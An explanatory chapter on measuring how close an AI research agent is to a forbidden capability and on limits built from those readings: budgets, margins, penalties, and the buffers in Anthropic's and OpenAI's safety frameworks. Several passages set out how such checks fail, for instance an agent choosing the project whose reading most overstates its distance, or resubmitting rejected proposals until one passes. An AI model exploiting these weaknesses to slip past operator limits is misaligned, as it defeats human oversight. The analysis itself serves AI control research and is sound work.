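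## Predicting the remaining work, and how one finding can remove it

The operator could also ask how much more work it would take to reach the forbidden capability. A forecaster can estimate this without choosing a particular factoring method, because any method that meets the thirty-day criterion counts. The estimate can also allow for steps that nobody has identified, so it doesn't require a complete list.

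### Remaining work as a value function

A plan, in this setting, is a rule for choosing what to try next given everything learned so far. The distance is then the expected cost of reaching *F* under the best plan available to the actor:

*d*(*K*, *F*) = the smallest expected cost, over all such plans, of getting from *K* to *F*.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, a value function gives the total future reward to expect from each state. If every hour of work counts as a reward of −1 until the actor reaches *F*, the value of a state is minus the expected number of hours left. The distance is therefore the negative of the value function for the forbidden goal.

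The plan must be one the actor could choose knowing only *K*, because with hindsight the best plan is to write down the right method at once, which would take anybody an afternoon. The plan must also aim at *F*, even though the agent isn't supposed to. Data on the agent's normal work would show only how long it might take to reach *F* by accident, and a thief who reads the agent's notes could be much faster.

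This measure gives a sensible result for the key that its owner split into five shares, because it includes the work of finding the missing notes. It also includes computation, and it is defined for a stated actor.

A correct forecast satisfies a simple equation. If the next step costs *c* and leads to a new stock *K*′, then

*d*(*K*, *F*) = *c* + the average of *d*(*K*′, *F*) over the possible results of the step.

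An hour of work on the best plan thus lowers the expected remaining work by one hour on average. Suppose the agent tries one idea a day, and each idea has a 1% chance of being the fast method. The expected remaining work is 100 days, and it stays at 100 after every failure until an idea works and it drops to zero. A 1% chance each day of a 100-day drop is an average fall of one day per day, as the equation requires. So a forecast can be exactly right and still give no warning, because it never passes through 50 or 10.

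There may also be no fast method, in which case the expected work is infinite. A common solution is to count success as 1 and multiply by a discount, such as 0.99, for every day it takes. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent is ten days from a method and an even chance that no method exists. The discounted value is 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.45, the same as for a certain success 79 days away. An operator who requires a margin of 60 days would therefore let the agent continue, despite a 50% chance that it would finish in ten. The operator would do better to ask for the probability of success within a stated time.

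### A predictor for mathematical proofs

The simplest way to train a predictor is to collect finished runs, label every state with the number of steps that remained, and fit a model to the labels. If the training minimises squared error, the ideal prediction is the average label of all the states that give the model the same input. Temporal-difference learning can update predictions while a run is still going. After each step, it moves the old state's prediction towards one plus the new state's prediction. It still needs some runs that reach the goal, because without them the predictions keep growing.

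*LeanProgress* (George, Huang et al., 2025) trained a predictor of this kind on finished proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A Lean proof begins with the theorem as its goal. Each command, called a tactic, replaces the current goals with new ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The remaining work is the number of tactics still to come.

An existing AI prover, Reprover, searched for proofs of theorems from two large collections. Where it found several proofs of a theorem, George and colleagues kept the shortest. The proofs averaged only 2.47 steps, so a predictor could have done well by always answering "one" or "two". They therefore kept 1% of the data from proofs of up to five steps, larger shares from longer proofs, and all the data from proofs of more than 20 steps, which raised the average to 10.1. The final dataset had about 80,000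 proofs, and they kept any theorem from appearing in both the training and the test data.

The predictor was a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. One version saw only the current goals, and the other also saw the tactics used so far. The table shows how often each version predicted the exact number of steps, and its average error in steps.

| Length of proof | Exactly right, goals only | Exactly right, with history | Mean error, goals only | Mean error, with history |
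|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 steps | 70.5% | 78.5% | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| 6–10 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 3.05 | 2.95 |
| 11–15 | 49.2% | 69.8% | 6.95 | 4.15 |
| 16–20 | 61.8% | 75.4% | 4.25 | 2.85 |
| 21 or more | 61.1% | 78.2% | 8.45 | 5.05 |
| All | 62.5% | 75.8% | 5.08 | 3.15 |

George and colleagues think the history helps because it reveals the overall strategy, such as repeated use of logarithms. An operator who keeps a full log of an agent's work would have the same advantage.

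The mean error of about three steps combines many perfect predictions with some very bad ones. For the longest proofs, 78.2% of the predictions were exactly right, so the other 21.8% must have been wrong by about 23 steps on average to produce a mean of 5.05. For the shortest proofs, the wrong predictions were off by about five steps on average. These proofs have at most five steps, so a prediction can't be more than five too low, and some of the wrong ones were probably much too high. Overestimates are the dangerous errors for an operator, because the agent would be nearly finished while the predictor showed plenty of work left.

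### What happened when the predictor guided a search

George and colleagues also used the predicted number of remaining steps to help Reprover find proofs. Reprover normally extends the partial proof to whose tactics it assigns the highest probability, and it proved 41.4% of the test theorems this way, with two minutes for each. It proved 45.2% when the prediction made up 20% of the score used to choose which partial proof to extend, 44.5% when it made up 50%, and only 18.5% when it made up the whole score.

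The predictor was exactly right three times out of four on finished proofs, but by itself it was less than half as good a guide to the search as Reprover's own probabilities. The likely reason is that its training data contained only states from successful proofs. Most states in a search lead nowhere, and the predictor had no examples of these to learn from.

*Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes the same weakness in earlier provers, whose approximate scores could trap them in a detailed proof of a pointless intermediate claim. It introduced a prover that first writes an outline with placeholders for the hard parts and fills them in later. This raised the length of the longest proof found in one collection from 10 steps to 26. But an outline can pass every check and still be worthless. To prove that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, the prover might assume that *a* = *b* and leave its proof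 for later. A count of remaining gaps would then put the prover one step from the end, even though that last gap can never be filled.

### Labels for a result that nobody has reached

A forbidden result has no finished runs to train a predictor on. The operator could train one on other results in number theory, but somebody eventually reached all of those. The predictor would learn what work looks like 200 hours before a success, but not how often similar work fails.

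If an agent abandons a route after 300 hours, we can't label it with the remaining work, which might have been one more hour or infinitely many. Statisticians call such data censored and can still use them, because they show that success takes more than 300 hours. If an agent has worked for 30,000 hours without success and its chance of success per hour never changes, we can be 95% confident that the expected remaining work is at least 10,000 hours. But without any successes, the data give no upper limit on the expected remaining work.

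The assumption of a constant chance also fails when a better model replaces the old one. In 2026, four leading models each tried once to solve a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 74 in a public list, and all four failed. A newer model, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all six attempts.

### Which Erdős problems turned out to be close

Those attempts were part of a benchmark by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, selected 68 of its 652 open problems as the most difficult and interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68 and the other models solved none. In further attempts with varying budgets, Astra solved three more.

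| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, and all of them failed.

The benchmark has no difficulty ratings for individual problems, so it can't show whether such ratings would have predicted which ones would be solved. It contains one broad prediction, Bloom's judgment that these 68 problems were among the hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, many through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The 68 may still have been harder than the 584 he left out. Testing this would require giving the same models the same budget for both groups.

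The age of a problem was a poor guide too. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, and asks how small the largest number can be compared with 2ⁿ. Powers of two give a ratio of 0.5, and the best known construction gave about 0.22. Erdős conjectured that the ratio could not get arbitrarily close to zero. Astra showed that it can, and the cheaper of its two successful attempts cost $405. The best known ratio would have been a poor measure of progress, because it stayed at about 0.22 until the problem was solved.

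Many open problems have had little attention. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), Bloom said that one problem AI had solved was very easy, and he doubted that people had thought about it seriously before. He chose the 68 problems partly to exclude such cases. Even so, Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed. On a first look, they think that Astra's six solutions to problem 74 contain three different arguments. If so, experts had missed at least three ways to solve it.

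A single expected value can also mislead. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, because $300 attempts succeeded 3% of the time. But a solution to problem 74 cost about $160 on average, while most of the other problems remained unsolved after several attempts, so hardly any problem is at the average distance from a solution. Even on problem 74, the most expensive success cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest.

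The ratings for Epoch's other set of unsolved problems measure how interesting a solution would be, not how hard it is to find. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem AI solved in that set was rated "Moderately Interesting". Such judgments can also change later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) records that Epoch removed a problem about hypergraphs because, in hindsight, it had not been notable enough. If experts revised difficulty ratings in the same way after seeing the solutions, the ratings would look more accurate than they had been. Epoch doesn't claim to know which problems are furthest from being solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that only an analysis of the solutions will show which problems, if any, required new theory.

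### Measuring exactly can mean arriving

In mathematics, remaining work has an exact measure, the length of the shortest proof. A program can find this length by trying all possible proofs in order of length, but as with *Kt*, the search gives the length only once it has found the proof.

*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) recounts a 1956 letter to John von Neumann in which Kurt Gödel asked whether there is a faster way. Gödel imagined a machine that decides whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. He wrote that if the time it needed grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. Nobody has found a machine that fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

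A machine that gave only the distance would also be dangerous. Suppose it could also show whether a proof of a given length exists that starts with certain symbols. Someone could test each possible first symbol until one worked, keep it, and repeat the process for each later position. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, finding a proof of 10,000 symbols would take at most 500,000 questions. An agent could use an exact value function in the same way, by looking up the remaining work after every possible next step and always choosing the step for which the work of that step plus the remaining work is lowest.

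An approximate predictor provides some of this help. The one George and colleagues trained made Reprover better at finding proofs, and they suggest using it as a reward in future training. So an operator who builds a good predictor for a forbidden result also builds a tool for reaching it, and has to keep the predictor away from the agent and from thieves.

A safe lower limit on the distance would avoid these problems, but such limits are very hard to prove. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlak (1998) explains that no computable function of a statement's length can bound the length of its proof. He adds that the only statements researchers could show to need long proofs were artificial ones, or natural ones in very weak systems. They could not rule out a short proof for any major open conjecture.

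### New axioms and proved lemmas

Logicians have also studied how much a single addition to what we know can shorten a proof. *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, 1971) showed that adding an axiom φ to a set of axioms *T* can shorten some proofs beyond any computable bound. This means that for any computable function *f*, some theorem of *T* has a proof of some length *n* with φ but no proof of length *f*(*n*) or less without it.

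The theorem requires *T* together with the denial of φ to be undecidable, a condition Pakhomov states in a set of slides. This means that no program can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from these axioms. Suppose some computable *f* limited the saving. For any statement ψ, the statement "φ or ψ" has a proof of a few lines when φ is an axiom. Without φ, it has a proof exactly when ψ follows from *T* and the denial of φ. A program could therefore check every proof from *T* up to the limit given by *f* and determine whether ψ follows. That would contradict undecidability, so no such *f* exists.

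This result doesn't apply to a lemma that the agent proves from axioms it already has. If *T* proves φ, then *T* and the denial of φ contradict each other. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a program could decide what follows by always answering "yes", and the condition fails. A proved lemma can shorten the remaining proof by at most about the length of the lemma's own proof, because anyone without the lemma can put its proof in front of the rest. If an agent writes a 30-page proof of a lemma and is then 5 pages from the goal, the goal was never more than about 35 pages away.

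But this limits only the pages saved, and you can't tell from a proof's length how much work it takes to find. A margin in pages would have to be larger than the longest proof the agent could add between two checks, and the operator would still need to know the length of an unwritten proof.

### Proofs without lemmas

A lemma can make a proof much shorter because we can use it many times. Suppose that 0 is green, and that whenever a number is green, so is the next one. To show that 1,048,576 is green, we could apply the rule 1,048,576 times. Or we could apply the rule twice to prove that the number two places after any green number is also green. Using this lemma twice proves the same for four places, using that one twice proves it for eight, and so on. Proving twenty such lemmas takes 40 steps, and applying the last one to 0 takes one more, for a total of 41.

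Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that every proof in pure logic that uses lemmas can be rewritten without them. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov each showed how much longer the rewritten proof can be. In *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, Orevkov (1979) constructed a series of statements whose proofs with lemmas grow in proportion to the statement's place in the series, while their proofs without lemmas grow faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials. One statement has a proof of at most 253 lines with lemmas, but needs at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses in resolution, a method that many automatic provers use.

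An operator who used a lemma-free prover to estimate the distance to such a result would conclude that it could never be reached, even though anyone who could state lemmas was at most 253 lines away. The estimate would fail as soon as the agent thought of the right lemma.

These theorems show that logic alone sets no general limit on how much a new axiom or a well-chosen lemma can shorten a proof. However, they concern the worst cases among infinitely many statements, and logicians built the examples to be extreme. The theorems don't show how often large reductions in proof length occur in ordinary research, or how long it takes to find the lemma.

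Smaller versions of the effect occur in practice. When an OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Lean version was longer mainly because the written proof could cite a deep result that the Lean library lacked. For someone who had only the library, adding that result would have removed most of the remaining work.

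### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the method he had in mind, which was firing protons at atoms. So few protons hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released.

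Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently arrived in London, read about the speech. He later said that he thought of another route soon afterwards. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more, and the process would sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934.

Rutherford had estimated how much work a known method would take, and he didn't know about Szilard's. But Szilard's idea left work to do, because he didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium nuclei split, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea. The case shows that a confident expert's estimate of the remaining work can prove wrong within weeks, but not that a single finding can remove all of that work.

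The Rutherford story is famous because he turned out to be wrong, and people rarely retell the many cases where an expert called something impossible and it never happened. To learn how often results come without visible progress beforehand, we need a list of targets written down before anyone knew the outcome, such as the 68 Erdős problems. Of these, 17 were solved within about two months of the launch and 51 were not, so sudden results were a minority but not rare.

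Even this list doesn't show how many of the 17 came without warning, because it has no earlier forecasts for each problem. It also covers only one field, over a short period when AI systems were improving fast. It is better evidence about the factoring agent than about mirror bacteria, where people would still need years of laboratory work after any new idea.

Rare jumps can still matter if the agent works quickly. Suppose one finding in 10,000 takes the agent from outside the margin to the forbidden result. An agent that records 1,000 findings a month would have about a 10% chance of such a jump in any month, and about a 70% chance within a year.

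## What measurement error does to budgets, margins and penalties

Readings of how close an agent is to a forbidden capability are sometimes wrong, and the damage a wrong reading does depends on the kind of limit the operator sets. A budget adds up thousands of readings, while a margin can fail because of a single wrong one. A proximity penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer work that looks safer than it is.

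### A cumulative budget that works

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, lets an agency publish figures about a population while revealing little about any one person. It sets a budget for disclosure, and the privacy losses from successive releases provably add up. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

The agency adds random noise to each figure before publishing it. Take two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in Anna's record. A publishing method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

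P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*).

With ε = 0.1, the contents of Anna's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Suppose someone knows every other record and thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna has a certain illness. After seeing the result, this person can be at most 52.5% sure that she has it. If the result is the number of ill people in the database, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people is enough to achieve this ε.

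Ten such figures have a total loss of at most ε = 1, because their ratios multiply and so the exponents add. An observer who starts out 50% sure can then become at most 73% sure. This limit holds whatever else she knows, however much computing power she has, and even if she chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The agency can therefore set a maximum total loss in advance and stop answering when it reaches that maximum.

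### Why the same budget fails for a capability

The agency chooses the noise it adds to each figure, so it knows the largest possible loss from that figure beforehand. An operator can't choose how much a finding will help, and can't add noise to a lemma either, because a lemma with random errors is usually false.

The losses also add up only if each new figure reveals no more than its limit allows, even to someone who has seen all the earlier ones. Adding fresh noise to each figure ensures this. The five shares of a key don't meet the condition, because the last share reveals the whole key to someone who has the other four.

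No calculation with the published figures can increase the loss, so the agency doesn't need to know what people do with them. But an agent's research consists largely of calculation, so a budget that counts only new material would miss much of its progress.

Differential privacy also protects facts about individuals while deliberately letting people learn general facts. If a survey shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more. This doesn't count as a loss of his privacy, because the survey would have shown the same thing without him. A fast factoring method is a general fact, so differential privacy is meant to let people learn it.

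An operator could still add up the measured falls in distance without any guarantee. Suppose the agent records 400 findings, and each brings it one hour closer. If every reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of two hours, the total of 400 hours will typically be off by only about 40, because random errors partly cancel. If each reading is instead a fifth too low, the total will be 80 hours too low, and this error grows in proportion to the number of findings.

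Remeasuring the whole stock each time avoids this accumulation. If the distance was 1,000 hours at the start and the cap is 400 hours, the agent has to stop when the distance reaches 600 hours. This is the same as a margin of 600 hours, so the rule for margins applies.

### Deleting notes

An operator whose agent has used up its budget might delete some of the agent's notes and let it continue. In differential privacy, deleting published figures does not restore any of the budget, because someone may have saved them. An agent's notes are easier to control, but the operator would have to find every copy, including those in the working context of other agents, and make sure nobody has trained the model on them.

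Even then, the agent may not be as far from the capability as before. Suppose it spent 300 hours finding a lemma, 290 of them on dead ends. If the operator deletes the lemma but keeps the record of the dead ends, the agent may find it again in about ten hours, so the deletion would justify returning only ten of the 300 hours to the budget. The agent can also infer roughly what the lemma was from later results that rely on it, and can see where to look from a gap in the files labelled "removed for safety".

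The operator could check the deletion by giving the remaining files to fresh copies of the agent and timing how long they take to recover the lemma, much as researchers measure how quickly a model relearns erased knowledge. But if a copy recovers the lemma, the operator has to delete it again.

### The margin rule

Let *m* be the margin and *s* the step size, and let *e* be the most by which a reading can overstate the distance. The operator takes a reading after every finding and lets the agent continue only if the reading is above *m*. The true distance is then more than *m* − *e*, and after one more finding it is more than *m* − *e* − *s*. To guarantee that the agent hasn't arrived, the operator needs

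*m* ≥ *s* + *e*.

Suppose distance is measured in hours of work for the small team in the factoring example. If one finding can save up to 40 hours and a reading can be up to 25 hours too high, the margin must be at least 65 hours. With a margin of 50, the operator would let the agent continue at a reading of 55, but the true distance might be 30, and the next finding could complete the method.

The margin has to be larger if the operator tests less often. With one test for every ten findings, it is 10 × 40 + 25 = 425 hours. If the agent records three more findings during each test, it is 545 hours.

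Real errors often have no upper limit, so the operator has to accept some risk. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 hours, one reading in 1,000 is more than 31 hours too high. But among 1,000 independent readings, there is a 63% chance that at least one is that much too high. Reducing that chance to 0.1% across all 1,000 readings requires an allowance of about 48 hours.

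A ladder of tests may need a much larger allowance. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the chance that the measured danger level is more than *e* below the true level is exp(−*ke*), where *k* describes the quality of the tests. Limiting that risk to 1% takes an allowance *e* of about 4.6/*k*, or 2.3 levels with good tests, where *k* is about 2. If danger begins at level 5 and the agent can gain one level between tests, it has to stop at a measured level of 1.7. With tests a quarter as good, the allowance is 9.2 levels, more than the five levels between zero and the threshold. A system already at level 5 would have an 8% chance of failing every test, so no margin on this scale could reduce the risk to 1%.

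If the step size is unbounded, no finite margin *m* satisfies the rule, because some possible finding would exceed it. Checking more often doesn't help, because the agent can cover the whole distance in one finding. The operator can then only make such a jump unlikely, which requires knowing how quickly jumps become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose one finding in 10,000 saves more than 40 hours, and the operator wants a jump across the margin to happen at most once in a million findings. If jumps become ten times rarer with every additional 10 hours, a margin of 60 hours is enough, before any allowance for error. If doubling the size of a jump only halves its frequency, the margin has to be 4,000 hours. Nobody has measured which pattern research findings follow more closely.

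### Anthropic's buffers

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to a margin of this kind. The policy linked stricter safeguards to dangerous capabilities and measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability without improvements in technique. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern.

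These are factors, so they multiply in the margin rule. Suppose a model is just below the trigger, at one sixth of the effective compute at which danger begins. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, to two thirds of that level. This leaves a factor of 1.5 for errors and for training that continues during the tests.

Anthropic wanted the buffer because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time, so a model could pass a threshold before anyone noticed. If a test triggered before the necessary security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

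The factor of six proved hard to justify. An October 2024 review, included in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic had instead relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, which amounts to assuming that the step size is small.

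The second version, from the same month, dropped the sixfold buffer because, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It kept the fourfold interval but doubled the time limit to six months, because the three-month limit had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In terms of the margin rule, Anthropic accepted more progress between tests in the hope of smaller measurement errors.

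Computing power also doesn't capture everything that makes a model more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) measured improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, in calendar months because the company had no better unit. It also allowed an official to shorten the fourfold interval for a model just below a threshold.

People disagreed even about the length of the interval. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company would only "routinely" check whether six months had passed, and a reply argued that this already meant a full assessment at least every six months. The disagreement matters because a margin has to cover the longest interval the rule permits.

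Version 3, from February 2026, has neither a compute interval nor a numerical buffer. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that stronger models were available before the studies ended.

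GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow. That seems right about the buffer, since a factor of six offers little protection if nobody can measure it. But while readers can learn about the risk from a report every few months, the report doesn't oblige anyone to stop at a stated distance.

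The 2023 rule would not have suited a research agent. The agent's weights can stay the same for months while its notes grow, so its effective compute wouldn't change and wouldn't trigger a test. The three-month time limit would still apply, but an agent that records 1,000 findings a month would add 3,000 between tests.

### When the test can't settle it

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do about an inconclusive measurement. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

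On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic uses of Astra for risky actions. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

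OpenAI then gathered more evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it also successfully attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, 25 days after saying that it couldn't rule this out.

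A developer following this rule treats a model as dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. Anthropic had a similar rule in 2025, under which it would act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Such a rule gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because uncertainty delays them. If models were presumed safe instead, a developer with poor tests could carry on for longer.

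How much doubt should trigger the rule depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *C* the cost of unnecessary precautions and *H* the cost of missing a real crossing. Precautions are worthwhile if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If missing a crossing is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should act at any probability above 1%. "Cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. Taken literally, it applies to almost every model, since tests can't prove that an ability is absent. Someone therefore has to judge how much doubt is enough, and people can disagree. Two weeks before the announcement, several safety experts told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that a recent hack appeared to show that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI placed its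 previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High, and said that Astra had not been involved in the hack.

The rule worked in this case in that later evidence confirmed the suspicion, but one confirmed case doesn't show how often the rule would cause unnecessary delays or miss a real crossing. The rule also took effect when Astra probably already had the capability. That can be early enough when safeguards make a dangerous model acceptable, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with stronger protections on 3 September. But it is too late when the rule forbids the capability itself. The factoring operator would have to stop the agent whenever the operator can't rule out that the next finding would complete the method.

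### Penalties based on what the agent could reach

A proximity penalty needs a formula that calculates its size from distance. Researchers have developed two related formulas to stop agents from causing unwanted side effects. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one of them, relative reachability, in 2018. It penalizes an agent for losing the ability to reach states of the world. For example, a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

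Let *R*(*y*, *x*) be how easily the agent can get from state *y* to state *x*. This is the average of γᴺ under the best plan, where *N* is the number of steps needed and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Compare the current state *c* with a baseline *b*, for example the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*c*, *x*), 0).

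For a forbidden capability, the operator needs the opposite sign, because the agent should pay for opening a route instead of closing one. The average also has to go, since one forbidden state would hardly affect an average over millions. If *K*₀ is the knowledge stock that would exist without the agent's work, the adapted penalty is

max(*R*(*K*, *F*) − *R*(*K*₀, *F*), 0).

Suppose γ is 0.99 per day, the method would be 300 days away without the agent's work, and it is now 100 days away. The penalty is 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.32. γ also determines how much more the penalty grows when the agent gets closer from an already short distance. The increase for a fall from 20 days to 10 is 1.2 times the increase for a fall from 40 to 30 if γ is 0.99, and 8.2 times if γ is 0.9. The operator can't tell from the distance measurement which γ is right.

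The baseline matters too. If a mathematician elsewhere publishes an important lemma, the agent would be closer to *F* even if it had done nothing. If the operator used the stock on the project's first day as the baseline, the agent would be penalized for the mathematician's work and could gain by preventing the publication.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation soon afterwards. It uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can even be random, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them. If *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the value the agent could still achieve for goal *i* after action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing, then up to a scaling factor

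penalty for *a* = λ × sum over all goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that seizes a lot of money or computing power could pursue many goals better, so it would pay a high price.

The operator could use reaching *F* as the only auxiliary goal and penalize each action *a* by λ × max(*Q*_F(*a*) − *Q*_F(∅), 0). The max replaces the absolute value, which would also penalize the agent for ruling out a route to *F*. Penalizing each action separately means the operator doesn't have to estimate what the world would look like if the agent had never started.

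Both adaptations penalize approaching *F* but don't forbid it. Reachability can't exceed 1, so if the operator multiplies the adapted reachability penalty by 10, the penalty can't exceed 10. If completing a theorem brings a reward of 12 and also completes the factoring method, the agent still gains by completing it. The operator could prevent this by combining the penalty with a margin, but the margin again requires a bound on the step size.

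### Choosing the project that looks safest

A penalty also changes which errors matter, because the agent chooses its work partly by the readings. Suppose it has 100 possible projects, and each would leave it 60 days from the forbidden result. The readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 days. They are right on average, but the agent picks the project with the highest reading.

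The largest of 100 independent normal errors is about 2.5 standard deviations above zero on average, so the chosen project will look about 85 days away, 25 days more than its true distance. With 10 projects the overstatement would be about 15 days, and with 1,000 about 32. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It occurs even when the agent is honest, and it would also affect an operator who chose the project from the same readings.

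Selection can also make a margin ineffective. If the operator requires at least 70 days, each of these projects should fail, and any single one has only a 16% chance of passing by mistake. But at least one of the 100 will almost certainly pass.

The overstatement is smaller when the projects' true distances differ, because a high reading then partly reflects a larger true distance. If the true distances vary as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 10 days, the chosen project's distance is overstated by about 18 days instead of 25. The overstatement is larger when big errors are more common than in a normal distribution. A measure that overlooks a whole route to *F* could overstate a project's distance by years, and an agent that searches widely is more likely to find a project with such an error.

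### Hiding the number, and other remedies

The operator could subtract 25 days from the chosen project's reading. But this correction depends on how many projects the agent considered, and the agent may have dropped most of them before writing anything down.

Hiding the readings prevents the agent from ranking its projects by them. But if the operator rejects projects with readings below 70 days and lets the agent propose another each time, the agent will get one accepted after about six attempts on average, without seeing a reading. A limit on new proposals would make this less likely.

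Choosing a project with one measure and checking it with another works better. If the two measures' errors are independent, the second reading for the chosen project will average 60 days, the true value. Averaging four independent measures before choosing also helps, because it halves the standard deviation of the error and reduces the overstatement from 25 days to about 12.5.

But measures with independent errors are hard to find. Even a question set, a step count and an expert forecast could all miss the same unknown route. If the errors of two measures have a correlation of 0.5, the second reading will still be about 12.5 days too high on average.

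The same applies to independent assessors. An update to version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve any reviewer. Both rules make it harder for the company to pick the most lenient reviewer, which would be another case of the selection effect. But they don't make the reviewers' errors independent, since experts who learned from the same literature tend to overlook the same things.

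The operator could also report a category instead of a number, such as "far" for readings above 70 days and "near" for the rest. About 16 of the 100 projects would be labeled "far" by mistake, and the agent couldn't tell which of them had the highest reading. If it picked one at random, the overstatement would be about 15 days instead of 25. But a fall from 200 days to 71 would go unnoticed, and a change of one day at the boundary could stop a project.

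### Who holds the description of the target

Anyone measuring the distance to a forbidden capability needs a description of it. A bare criterion, such as factoring a new 2,048-bit key within thirty days, is usually harmless. A measure that gives warning before the agent reaches the capability needs more detail, such as a list of milestones or a forecast of which step would help most. That added detail would also make the description more useful to someone who wanted the capability.

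This makes some of the remedies riskier. Every independent assessor needs a description, so each one is another person who could leak it. A second measure may have to list routes that the first left out, and the two lists together reveal more routes than either does alone.

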